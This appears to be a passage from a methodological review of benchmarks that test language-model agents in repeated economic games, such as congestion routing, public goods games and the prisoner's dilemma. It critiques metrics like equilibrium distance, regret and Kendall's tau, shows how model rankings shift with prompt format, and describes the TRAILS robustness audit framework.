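The drivers' total cost is lowest when a and b are each 10 or 11, which means two to four drivers use the link. The total is then 5,360 points, or 297.8 per driver. With two drivers on the link, those two pay 200 points each and the other 16 pay 310, which is 10 more than each driver pays in a 9–9 split. A measure of total earnings does not reflect this inequality. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) also describes a welfare measure that multiplies the players' gains over their lowest possible payoffs, which favours more equal results.

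The same formula estimates the travel costs of GPT-4o's drivers under each history format. Because a and b are squared, fluctuating traffic leads to higher costs than steady traffic with the same averages. The estimates assume that the published spreads are standard deviations over single rounds, as their size suggests.

| Format | Average number of drivers on the link | Estimated cost per driver |
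|---|---|---|
| Full chat, payoffs, everyone's actions | 4.74 | 349 |
| Full chat, payoffs, own actions | 8.25 | 325 |
| Full chat, regrets, everyone's actions | 9.90 | 329 |
| Summarised, payoffs, everyone's actions | 10.88 | 319 |
| Summarised, payoffs, own actions | 15.90 | 347 |
| Summarised, regrets, everyone's actions | 17.36 | 356 |
| Full chat, regrets, own actions | 17.52 | 353 |
| Summarised, regrets, own actions | 17.71 | 358 |

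Drivers lost the most points in the format closest to equilibrium. They also lost many points in the format furthest from equilibrium, because they kept swinging between the two original routes. If traffic there had stayed steady at the same averages, each driver would have lost about 298 points, almost the lowest possible. Distance from equilibrium is therefore a poor guide to whether a group earns more or less.

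Goodyear and colleagues coloured their chart of payoffs on this network to show that "lower payoffs are more desirable". That makes sense if the aim is to reproduce equilibrium, and Rapoport and colleagues found that people also converged on the link despite a sharp fall in earnings. It would make less sense to someone who wanted a high payoff and whose agent had just spent 358 points. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) uses equilibrium only to test whether players respond to a game's incentives, "not whether that behavior is optimal or desirable".

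Even as a test of strategy, distance from equilibrium can make play look better than it is. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far the players' overall move frequencies are from the nearest equilibrium, and warns that play can match the equilibrium frequencies and still be exploitable from round to round. A player who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order plays each move a third of the time, as in equilibrium, but an opponent who notices the pattern can then win every round.

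### Putting group earnings on a scale

Raw points are hard to compare between games, so *ToMPO* (2025) divides the group's total payoff in the final round by the highest possible total. On the linked network, equilibrium leaves each driver with 40 of 400 starting points, while the best split leaves an average of 102.2, so equilibrium scores 0.39. The people in the original experiment started with 420 points, so identical play would score 0.49 for them, because the extra 20 points per driver are added to both totals.

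Sinishaw and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring from the worst symmetric equilibrium. For results above that equilibrium, the score amounts to

(actual joint payoff − equilibrium payoff) / (best joint payoff − equilibrium payoff).

On this scale, the equilibrium on the linked roads scores 0 and a 9–9 split scores 0.96, whatever the starting points. Results worse than the equilibrium score below 0.

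Negative results, in which players earn less than they would in the worst equilibrium, are common in some games. In the game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), players can pay towards a shared target. If the group misses it, they lose what they have kept with probability p. When nobody pays, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p) points, and in any equilibrium that reaches the target each keeps 20. For p between 0.5 and 1, nobody paying is the worst equilibrium. Copies of Qwen3-235B earned less than they would have expected to if nobody had paid in all 40 of their games, because they paid and then missed the target. Grok 4.20 did so in 93 percent of games by overpaying. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 25 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in none.

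When p is below 0.5, the only equilibrium is for no one to pay, which leaves each player with more than 20 points. All five models earned less than this in at least 80 percent of their games. Leaving the equilibrium lowered the players' scores here, although it would have helped the drivers on the linked roads.

### Few switches

Goodyear and colleagues measure stability by counting how often each driver changes routes, which can happen at most 39 times in 40 rounds. On the two-road network, a low count can mean that the 18 drivers have settled into a 9–9 split, which is a good outcome, but the count is just as low if they have all settled on one road, where each loses 390 points instead of 300.

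Ezaki and colleagues warned 50 drivers about crowding. These drivers rarely changed roads, yet their trips took over 50 percent longer than those of drivers who choose a road by coin toss every morning and so change roads half the time.

Equilibrium also doesn't require stability. In the two-road equilibrium where drivers choose by coin toss, each driver switches roads 19.5 times on average. A switch count is useful alongside earnings or regret because it can distinguish a group that has settled from one whose average looks good by chance, but it can't show whether the group settled on a good outcome.

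### Kendall's tau

An average over 40 rounds also hides whether play improved. Goodyear and colleagues therefore use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between the round number and the distance from equilibrium. To calculate it, take every pair of rounds and check whether the distance was larger or smaller in the later round. Without ties,

tau = (pairs where it grew − pairs where it shrank) / (all pairs).

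Suppose the distances in four rounds are 16, 10, 12 and 4. Comparing each round with every later one gives six pairs. The distance shrinks in five of them and grows in one, so tau is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. A value of −1 means the distance shrank every time, and a value near 0 means there was no consistent trend. The same calculation for forty rounds uses 780 pairs.

Tau depends only on the order of the distances, not their size. The sequences 36, 34, 32, 30 and 36, 24, 12, 0 both have a tau of −1, although only the second reaches equilibrium. A more negative tau therefore does not mean faster or more complete convergence.

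Tau is also uninformative about players who start at equilibrium. If they make occasional slips at random, tau will be around zero, the same as for a group that herds and never learns. If their only slip comes in the last round, tau is positive, which looks like play getting worse. If their distance from equilibrium never changes, every pair of rounds is tied, and tau is undefined because the usual correction for ties divides by zero.

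This is why Goodyear and colleagues had to leave out two runs on the linked network. Runs in their format averaged 17.52 drivers on the link, so these two were probably among the closest to equilibrium in the experiment. Reporting the average distance from equilibrium in the first and last ten rounds would keep such runs in the results.

### Two kinds of cumulative regret

Cumulative regret has two common definitions. Adding up the per-round regrets used so far in the routing game compares a player with someone who makes the best choice in every round. Theorists call this dynamic regret. The more usual definition compares the player with someone who picks one option and sticks to it:

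regret = player's total loss − total loss of the best fixed option.

Suppose 17 drivers on the two-road network all switch roads together every round, while the 18th always takes O-L-D. This driver loses 390 and 220 points in alternate rounds. Always taking O-R-D would have lost the same total over an even number of rounds, so the driver's regret against the best fixed option is zero. But taking the empty road each time would have lost 220 points a round, so the driver's dynamic regret averages 85 points a round. On the linked network, both definitions give the same regret because the link is the best choice in every round.

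A learning method is "no-regret" if its regret against the best fixed option grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even in the worst case. Its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. Multiplicative weights is a standard method of this kind. It gives each option a weight of 1 and chooses options with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it updates every weight:

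new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss).

Here η is the learning rate, which determines how strongly one round's result changes the next choice. The method needs full feedback because it also updates the options the player did not choose.

If every player uses a no-regret method, their play over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint choices in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single option. This condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium and does not guarantee high earnings. For example, two players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma meet it, although both would earn more if they cooperated.

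### Do language models have low regret?

Park, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested GPT-4 and several other models against this standard. In their basic task, the model divided its probability between two options in each of 25 rounds. After each round, it received the loss for each option, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt contained all previous losses but no instruction to minimise regret.

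They estimated how fast regret grew by fitting it to a power of the number of rounds. With an exponent of 1, doubling the rounds doubles the regret, while with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the rounds raises the regret by about 41 percent.

| Sequence of losses | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Random, bell-shaped | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
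| Steady trend | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Wave | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

All these exponents are below 1, but over 25 rounds an exponent of 0.99 is hardly different from 1. GPT-4 did much better, and sometimes had lower regret than two tuned no-regret algorithms, one of which was closely related to multiplicative weights (*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, 2024, long version, appendix). In runs of 500 rounds, GPT-4o's regret grew faster than that of both algorithms on all four kinds of sequence.

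Park and colleagues also had copies of a model play repeated games, including six types of two-player game and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. The models didn't see the payoff table, but after each round they learned what each of their options would have earned. GPT-4's exponents rose from 0.63 with two players to 0.80 with four, and GPT-3.5's were between 0.90 and 0.93.

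GPT-4 failed when the losses were designed to mislead it. In one sequence, the better option alternated every round, with some noise, and the gap between the options widened over time. A player who picks whatever did better last time is wrong every time. GPT-4's regret grew with an exponent of 1.96, and GPT-4 Turbo's with an exponent of 2.0. Regret can't keep growing this fast, because a player can lose at most 10 points per round. In the other sequence, the program used the model's probabilities to set the losses, assigning a loss of 10 points to the option the model favoured and none to the alternative. A player who puts all its probability on one option loses 10 points every round, while always choosing the better option would lose at most 5 per round on average. The exponents were 1.13 for GPT-4 and 1.08 for GPT-4 Turbo.

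Their second test checks whether average regret per round falls more often than chance would predict. The test is weak over such short runs. Even the algorithm with a no-regret guarantee did not show a significant decline on either misleading sequence. The exponents above 1 are better evidence that GPT-4 had trouble than its failure on this test is.

Summaries do not always help. In another 500-round sequence, the better option alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 had very low regret when it saw every past loss, but much higher regret when it saw only each option's total loss. Unlike the summaries in the routing study, these totals leave out the order of events.

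These models are old, and Park and colleagues say they did not aim to settle whether language models are no-regret learners. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) still describes regret minimisation as unsolved for current models, but knowing which sequences a model fails on is more useful than a general verdict.

### Beating an algorithm that learns slowly

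Goodyear and colleagues compared GPT-4o with multiplicative weights and with EXP3, a related method that uses only the payoff of the option it chose. On the linked network, GPT-4o was closer to equilibrium than either method when given summarised regrets and its own actions. An average of 17.71 drivers took the link with GPT-4o, compared with 13.87 for multiplicative weights and 13.81 for EXP3.

The learning rate explains most of the gap with multiplicative weights. The researchers set it to 0.75 after rescaling payoffs from 0–400 to 0–1. When nearly everyone is on the link, another route has a payoff 30 points lower, or 0.075 on the new scale. One round then multiplies that route's weight, relative to the link's, by e^(−0.75 × 0.075), or about 0.945, so drivers move to the link slowly. A round-by-round calculation using average traffic gives about 6 drivers on the link in round 1, 15 in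 round 20 and 17 in round 40. The average over all rounds is 13.8, almost exactly the published figure. With a learning rate ten times as high, the average would be above 17.

Any method that begins by picking one of the three routes at random puts about 6 of the 18 drivers on the link in round one. Even if all 18 take the link in the other 39 rounds, the average is (6 + 39 × 18)/40 = 17.7. GPT-4o's best format therefore did about as well as the simple rule of choosing at random once and then taking whichever route would have been best in the previous round. Unlike the algorithms, GPT-4o also had the cost formulas from the start.

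The EXP3 result has a different problem. EXP3 adds random exploration so that it keeps learning about every option:

probability = (1 − γ) × share of total weight + γ / number of options.

With γ at 0.75 and three routes, no route can have a probability above 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. At most 9 drivers could take the link on average, so the published 13.81 can't come from standard EXP3 with this setting. The formula in the paper has the exploration term in the wrong place, and the program may contain the same mistake. The result is so close to the one for multiplicative weights that the drivers may not have been exploring at all.

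Goodyear and colleagues also chose the best of eight formats for GPT-4o but gave each algorithm only one setting. A fair comparison would tune both GPT-4o and the algorithms on one network and test them on another. Park and colleagues did tune their algorithms, which makes GPT-4's wins in their study more convincing.

On the two-road network, GPT-4o differed from the algorithms mainly in switching roads less often. This is partly because the algorithms draw a route at random every round, so with equal weights on the two roads they switch half the time, even after they have nothing left to learn.

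### Playing like people

A model used to simulate people should also make their mistakes. In the beauty contest game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. People's guesses average 36.7 in the classic experiment, so the best guess in a large group of them is about 24.5. A player in that group would lose by guessing either 0, as the theory predicts, or 36.7, as a typical person would.

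*Strategizing with AI* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested guess lower than people do, which is closer to equilibrium but less like human play. But in a two-player version, where the lower number always wins, none of the models played the dominant strategy of guessing 0.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested which technical settings make models more like people. The study used one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, and tested all 360 combinations of six model sizes, five temperatures, two levels of numerical precision, two kinds of training and three framings. The models played the beauty contest and a ten-round public goods game. In the public goods game, four players each received 20 tokens per round, and every token in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player.

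Teo compared whole distributions of contributions because a model can match people's average without playing like any of them. For example, if half the people contribute nothing and half contribute 20 tokens, a model that always contributes 10 has the same average. One of the study's measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is based on the share of people who contribute a given amount or less and the same share for model players. The distance is the largest difference between the two shares at any amount. It is 0 for identical distributions and 0.5 in this example.

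Against 96 human participants in the public goods game, the average distance ranged from 0.40 for the largest model (32 billion parameters) to 0.52 for the one with 7 billion. The smallest, with half a billion, scored 0.41, so size affected the match but larger models weren't consistently more human. Teo publishes these distances by size only. For the other settings, the study shows how they changed the models' behaviour, which is weaker evidence about the match:

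- Models trained to follow instructions contributed more in round one than base models, which only continue a text. This was the largest effect on opening contributions.
- Higher temperature widened the spread of opening contributions, but around a single typical choice. People's choices cluster in several places.
- Larger models contributed less in the second half of the game.
- Numerical precision had no detectable effect.
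- Framing had no overall effect, though larger models responded to competitive wording by contributing less.

Teo concludes that no setting reproduced the human distribution. The published distances are averages over about 60 settings each, so they can't confirm this for every setting, but the trend over time supports it. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, whereas the models' contributions rose on average at every size, and the steepest decline in any setting was 0.63 tokens per round.

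The largest model resembled people by another measure. When Teo told it what the others would contribute, its own contribution rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. But in the beauty contest it guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. A model can therefore respond to others much as people do even though its choices don't vary or change over time as people's do.

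Matching a human average is much easier. On the linked roads, multiplicative weights with its arbitrary learning rate came within 0.95 drivers of the human average of 14.82, closer than GPT-4o in any of its eight formats. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, choosing roads by coin toss matches the human groups' average trip time but not the differences between individuals. The share of rounds spent on the quieter road had a standard deviation of 0.27 among people who received the warning, compared with 0.09 among coin-tossers.

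Teo came closer to the human spread by pooling choices from different settings. Relative dispersion rose from 0.109 with one setting to 0.179 with the mixture, compared with 0.200 for people. Pooling is a sensible way to create variety among simulated players, but two distributions can have the same spread and different shapes. A stronger test would fix the mixture in advance and use it to predict people's choices in a new game.

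## When a difference between models is a difference in design

On the road network with the free link, GPT-4o put between 4.74 and 17.71 of its 18 drivers on the link, depending on which of eight formats the prompt used to present earlier rounds. Multiplicative weights, the learning algorithm that Goodyear and colleagues used for comparison, put 13.87 there. GPT-4o was closer to equilibrium than the algorithm in four formats and further from it in the other four. Its average across all eight was 12.8, slightly further from equilibrium than the algorithm, but its best result was much closer.

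These results don't contradict one another, because a score belongs to a model and a set-up together. Let S(m, d) be the average score of model m under set-up d, where d covers everything in the experiment except the model, including the wording of the prompt. "Model A plays better than model B" can then mean three things:

- A scores higher under one particular set-up, so S(A, d) > S(B, d). This matters to someone who will use exactly that set-up.
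- A scores higher on average over all reasonable set-ups. This matters to someone who can't control how other people will write the prompt.
- A scores higher when each model gets the set-up that suits it best. This matters to a company that will tune the prompt before it releases an agent.

Giving every model the same prompt is a fair procedure, but it can favour one model by accident, since researchers have to develop the prompt on some model. Fontana and colleagues, for example, tuned their history window to Llama 2 before using it for two other models.

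To answer the third question, a researcher should choose each model's prompt on one set of runs, score it on new runs, and allow every model the same number of attempts, because the best of eight noisy scores is partly luck.

### Four models and three persona formats

In the persona experiment by Ye and colleagues, four models played copies of themselves with the same persona written as prose, a bullet list or a table. The results can be used to check whether a ranking of the models stays the same when the format changes. The published tables give cooperation rates only for GPT-5.2. For the other three models they give the changes between formats, which still limit what the rates can have been. Claude's cooperation fell by 77.7 percentage points when the bullet list replaced the prose, so it was at least 77.7 percent with the prose and at most 22.3 percent with the list.

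The payoffs narrow the limits further. Two players average 3 points each if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does, so

average payoff = 1 + 2 × cooperation rate + ½ × share of rounds in which only one player cooperates.

Gemini's cooperation fell by 36.0 points when the table replaced the prose. That alone would lower the average payoff by 0.72, but the payoff fell by 0.787. The remaining 0.067 must come from a 13.4-point drop in the share of one-sided rounds. At least 13.4 percent of the rounds with the prose were therefore one-sided, so Gemini cooperated in at most 93.3 percent of its moves across all rounds with the prose.

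The same reasoning for the other models gives these possible cooperation rates, in percent:

| Model | Prose | Bullet list | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2 | 23.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84–100 | 7–22 | 70–86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36–93 | 0–58 | 0–57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9–100 | 8–99 | 1–92 |

With the table format, GPT-5.2 cooperated more than the other models, whatever their exact rates. With the bullet list, DeepSeek cooperated more than GPT-5.2 if DeepSeek's rate with the prose format was above 24.3 percent. The four models would keep the same order in all three formats only if their rates with the prose format fell within narrow ranges: 85 to 98 percent for Claude, 43 to 56 percent for Gemini and 9 to 22 percent for DeepSeek.

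Gemini was probably outside that window. Its cooperation differed by only 0.3 points between the bullet list and the table against a copy of itself, and by an average of 0.4 points against the four fixed programs. The simplest explanation is that it defected almost all the time with both formats, which would put its cooperation with the prose at about 36 percent. In that case, the order of at least one pair of models must have changed with the format. If DeepSeek cooperated less than Gemini with the prose, it cooperated more than Gemini with the bullet list. If it cooperated more than Gemini with the prose, it cooperated more than GPT-5.2 with the bullet list and less than GPT-5.2 with the table.

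So the models' ranking very likely depends on the format. Ranking them by points would have the same problem, since pairs that cooperate more earn more.

### Claude, GPT and Gemini with different opponents

Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and found that they played alike in competitive and coordination games but differed widely in cooperation games, where GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5 percent of its decisions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5 percent. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation.

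The study gave all models the same prompt structure, the full history and the number of rounds, and used the same temperature and randomised option labels. But the set of opponents differed. The 16 mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as a set of fixed programs, while the nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, played only the programs.

How often opponents cooperate has a large effect on Opus 4.6's cooperation rate and almost none on GPT-5 Nano's. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after an opponent defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in about 71 percent of rounds against opponents that cooperate in three quarters of rounds, and in about 27 percent against opponents that cooperate in one quarter. The figures for GPT-5 Nano were 2.1 and 1.0 percent, so it would defect nearly always,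 whatever its opponents did.

The same confound affects the gap between Anthropic's cheaper and frontier models. The two Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time, and the four frontier models about 70 percent. Affonso suggests that cooperation grows with capability, but the Haiku models also played against GPT-5 Nano and other models that usually defected. Running the frontier models against the same 16 opponents would show whether capability explains the gap.

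Comparisons within each group are safer. Among the cheaper models, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Among the frontier models, all four Anthropic models had cooperation rates at least 12 percentage points higher than any OpenAI or Google model. The differences between developers are therefore probably real under this prompt, but at the frontier they are much smaller than the headline range.

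Some of the remaining gap comes from telling the players when the game will end. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round ten, while Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 percent of the time. If all the games had lasted ten rounds, this round would account for more than a third of the 15-point difference between the two models' overall rates. The rates might well be closer if the players didn't know which round was the last.

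The contrast between convergence and divergence also depends partly on how the differences are calculated. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent, which Affonso describes as a 48-fold variation. Defection rates therefore ranged from 28.5 to 98.5 percent, a ratio of 3.5. Coordination rates ranged from 62 to 85 percent, so the worst model failed to coordinate about 2.5 times as often as the best. The coordination category includes matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other doesn't, so two good players match only half the time. Cooperation still varied more than coordination (by 70 percentage points, compared with 23), but the 48-fold figure is mostly due to GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate being close to zero.

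Affonso registered tests with other cover stories, goals and personas but did not run them at scale. The study therefore answers only the first of the three questions, and only for one prompt.

### Reasoning models and a goal that nobody stated

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than conventional ones. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and the program multiplied the common pool by 1.6.

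Each round, players also chose between two groups with separate pools. Members of one group received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on other members. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
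| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The four conventional models contributed more than all the reasoning models, but the two groups differ in other ways. All the reasoning models come from OpenAI, while two of the conventional ones come from Meta and DeepSeek. (OpenAI's own conventional models also contributed more than its reasoning models, so the developer can't be the whole explanation.)

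Only the three o3-mini rows vary reasoning while keeping the model the same. In those rows, contributions rose with more reasoning but payoffs fell, and with high reasoning payoffs were below the 40 tokens that everyone would get if nobody contributed. Punishment probably explains much of the drop, since o3-mini used it more, relative to rewards, at higher reasoning settings. Whether reasoning made o3-mini more or less cooperative therefore depends on whether cooperation is measured by contributions or by group payoffs.

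The prompt also stated no goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left it out deliberately to see what models do without a push in either direction, which is reasonable to study. But a model without a stated goal has to guess one, and a reasoning model may be more likely to treat the game as a problem with a correct answer and assume that it should maximise its own tokens. The measured gap would then reflect differences in how models guess the goal, and might disappear if the prompt stated any goal clearly.

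*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares two authors with this one, did state a goal. It told every player to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas. In a single round, all the recent models nearly always defected, including two that did not use reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, and some of that came from a misunderstanding. In some cases it recognised that one move was dominant but still chose at random between the moves to "stay unpredictable".

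Both studies tested GPT-4o, though perhaps not the same version. In the 15-round game, no GPT-4o player ever counted as a free rider, defined as a player who contributed 5 tokens or fewer. In the single-round public goods game, GPT-4o contributed nothing about 80 percent of the time. The single-round game had a stated goal, fewer players, no punishment and no later rounds, and any of these, or a combination, could explain the different results.

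Tewolde and colleagues also test the effect of reasoning more cleanly, because they ran Gemini 3 Flash both with and without it. The next table shows average payoffs under four sets of rules, on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. With repetition, the same players have an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players get new partners every round and see those partners' recent records. With contracts, players can agree on payments that depend on their moves, so a player can score above 1.

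| Model | One round | Repetition | Reputation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Reasoning made little difference to Gemini's score, but the rules made a larger difference to the models' ranking. Gemini without reasoning ranked first with repetition and last with reputation, while Qwen ranked fifth with repetition and first with reputation. The margins of error in these two columns are 0.12 to 0.18, so the reversal is only suggestive. The reasoning settings also varied, with Gemini on medium and Claude and GPT-5.2 on low. This may matter, because changing the reasoning setting was enough to reverse the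 order of two OpenAI models in the two-road game with a warning.

Even with the rules and the prompt fixed, a model's ranking can depend on which other models are playing. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. They started with equal shares of all six models, and over 1,000 steps each model's share grew or shrank with its earnings. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen fell from second best in the original mixture to second worst in the final one. They argue that in games like these, a model's performance exists only relative to a population of players.

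### How much 720 choices are worth

A comparison of two models also needs a measure of uncertainty, and the number of choices doesn't reliably indicate how uncertain the result is. One run of the route-choice game contains 720 choices, but they aren't independent because the drivers react to one another.

Suppose each of N choices has variance σ² and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then

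(σ² / N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With independent choices, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/N. The N correlated choices are therefore worth N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2 this is

720 / (1 + 719 × 0.2) = 720 / 144.8 ≈ 5.

For a route that about half the drivers choose, the standard error is about 22 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the choices were treated as independent. Longer games barely reduce this error, because one run can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent choices, which is 5 here. Ten separate runs would provide about as much information as 50 independent choices.

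The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the true figure can be negative. If drivers on two roads have learned to balance the traffic, one driver's move to a road makes another driver less likely to move there, so the average is steadier than it would be if they chose independently. The safest approach is to calculate one number for each run, such as the average share of drivers on the link, and compare those numbers, because this doesn't require estimating the correlation.

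Ye and colleagues did this, and their confidence interval for GPT-5.2's drop with the bullet list extends about 13 points on either side. If they had treated the 600 moves in each format as independent, it would have extended only about 3.5 points. The drop is larger than either margin, but a drop of 8 points would have seemed reliable with the narrower interval when it could easily have been due to chance.

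### What each remedy rules out

| Remedy | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A crossed design, with every model under every prompt and against every opponent | Gaps that arise because models faced different conditions | Conditions outside the chosen set |
| Several prompts per model | A result that depends on one phrasing | Which prompts count as reasonable |
| Comprehension checks | Misreading of the rules or the history | Whether the model uses what it has understood |
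| Fixed opponents | Gaps that arise because models met different players | How two models that react to each other would play |
| Runs as the unit of analysis | False precision from counting moves | Flaws that all the runs share |
| Logged settings and raw answers | Disputes about what the experimenters did | Everything that nobody goes back to check |

A crossed design is the most useful of these because it shows whether the gap between two models stays the same when the prompt changes, even if some of the cooperation rates are unknown. Replacing the prose persona with the bullet list lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75.2 points and DeepSeek's by 1.3, so the gap between them changed by 73.8 points, regardless of DeepSeek's starting rate. Statisticians call this an interaction. When it is large, the average gap over the two formats is a poor description of the gap in either one.

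Prompts should differ by more than a synonym or two. Reporting the spread of scores across prompts alongside the average also helps, because the average alone doesn't distinguish a model that scores 60 under every prompt from one that scores 20 under half of them and 100 under the rest.

Llama 2's play against the constant defector showed that comprehension checks alone aren't enough. Fixed opponents are best used alongside games between models, as a common basis for comparison.

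Runs that share a flaw can agree closely and still mislead. The four frontier Claude models in Affonso's study had cooperation rates within 2.5 points of one another, but they all had the same prompt and the same opponents. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of how they would play under another prompt.

Good logs take little effort to keep. For every decision in the prisoner's dilemma, Ye and colleagues recorded the full prompt, the raw answer, both players' moves and payoffs, and whether the program could read the answer. Anyone can therefore count how many unreadable answers were recorded as defections. Public data also let readers resolve errors in the write-up. Affonso reports 54,560 trials for the cheaper models alone but 51,906 for the whole study, and readers can count the trials in the published files.

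### TRAILS and the audit card

Ye and colleagues have organised checks of this kind into a system called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It builds on their distinction between design changes and representation changes, with eight dimensions of design on three levels and five of representation. Most of the experiments in earlier sections fit into it:

| Part of TRAILS | What can vary | An example from the games |
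|---|---|---|
| Design, individual player | The model and its settings, the player's traits and goals, its way of reasoning, its memory | Showing 2 or 80 past rounds |
| Design, interaction | Who acts when and sees what, outside interventions | Sending a traffic warning to some drivers or to all |
| Design, whole system | The environment, the size and mix of the population | Adding the free link |
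| Representation | Format, order of instructions, wording, presentation of the history, order of events | Writing a persona as prose or as a list |

The boundary between design and representation isn't always clear. The examples of design include a memory of the last few rounds, while the examples of representation include showing the last three turns instead of the full history, which also removes information.

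TRAILS also leaves out how researchers measure the result, which Ye and colleagues treat as a separate stage. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to rank models, because the ranking can depend on the measure. In the public goods study, GPT-4o ranked fourth by contributions and first by payoff.

The Social Simulation Audit Card applies the taxonomy to a single claim. The researcher first writes down the claim and what would count as preserving it, for example that model A cooperates more than model B by at least 10 points. Next comes a list of changes to test. For each one, the researcher decides whether it is relevant to the claim, as a moral framing is and a bullet point isn't. The researcher has to fix the changes, the number of runs and the tolerance before looking at results, then report the effects and choose one of four verdicts:

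- **Robust**: the claim holds under every change tested, and the tests were broad and precise enough to matter.
- **Scope-limited**: the claim holds only under some of the meaningful conditions, so it needs a qualification.
- **Implementation-sensitive**: a change that should be irrelevant substantially alters the conclusion.
- **Inconclusive**: the tests were too few or too imprecise to tell.

Ye and colleagues used the card to assess the claim that two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperate stably, and classified it as implementation-sensitive because the result depended on the persona format. The claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates more than DeepSeek would most likely get the same classification.

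Their own audits show how easy it is to skip a step. They also tested whether 100 simulated social-media users form an echo chamber, mostly interacting with users who share their views. The test was inconclusive because they had not said how much clustering would count as an echo chamber. In the prisoner's dilemma, the history format had a 6.2-point effect. They left open whether that was acceptable, because they had set no tolerance.

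An audit can also give different results the second time. In their earlier paper, Ye and colleagues found that showing GPT-5.2's users ten posts instead of five raised a measure of clustering by 0.030, while making users active more often had no significant effect. In the later paper, the extra posts raised it by only 0.001 and the extra activity raised it by a significant 0.068. Either the runs or the way they calculated the outcome must have changed, because the different statistical test they used in the later paper wouldn't change the size of an estimated effect.

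### Objections to auditing

Every empirical method is sensitive to its details. Survey results depend on how the questions are worded, and the results of older computer simulations depend on their starting conditions. Ye and colleagues accept this, but note that other fields have developed routines for dealing with it. Machine learning researchers test a system on data it has not seen and remove its parts one at a time. Social scientists sometimes run an analysis in every defensible way and report all the results, which they call a multiverse analysis. Experiments with language models need an equivalent, particularly because nobody can tell by reading two prompts whether a model will respond to them in the same way.

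This is a good answer, but it leaves open how much sensitivity is too much. For a ranking, a natural standard is whether the sensitivity changes the order of the models, since that would undermine the claim. Sensitivity that moves all the models up or down together is harmless.

Another objection is that language models aren't people, so even robust results from them aren't evidence about human behaviour. This is a strong objection to using models to test policies, but it doesn't apply to studies of the models themselves.

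The most practical objection is that a small laboratory can't make enough model calls to test every design choice on several models. Testing four models with three persona formats took 360 runs between copies of the same model, or 7,200 moves. Ten runs of the route-choice game with 18 drivers take the same number of moves. Testing the same four models on both road networks with all eight history formats, at 30 runs each, would take about 1.4 million calls.

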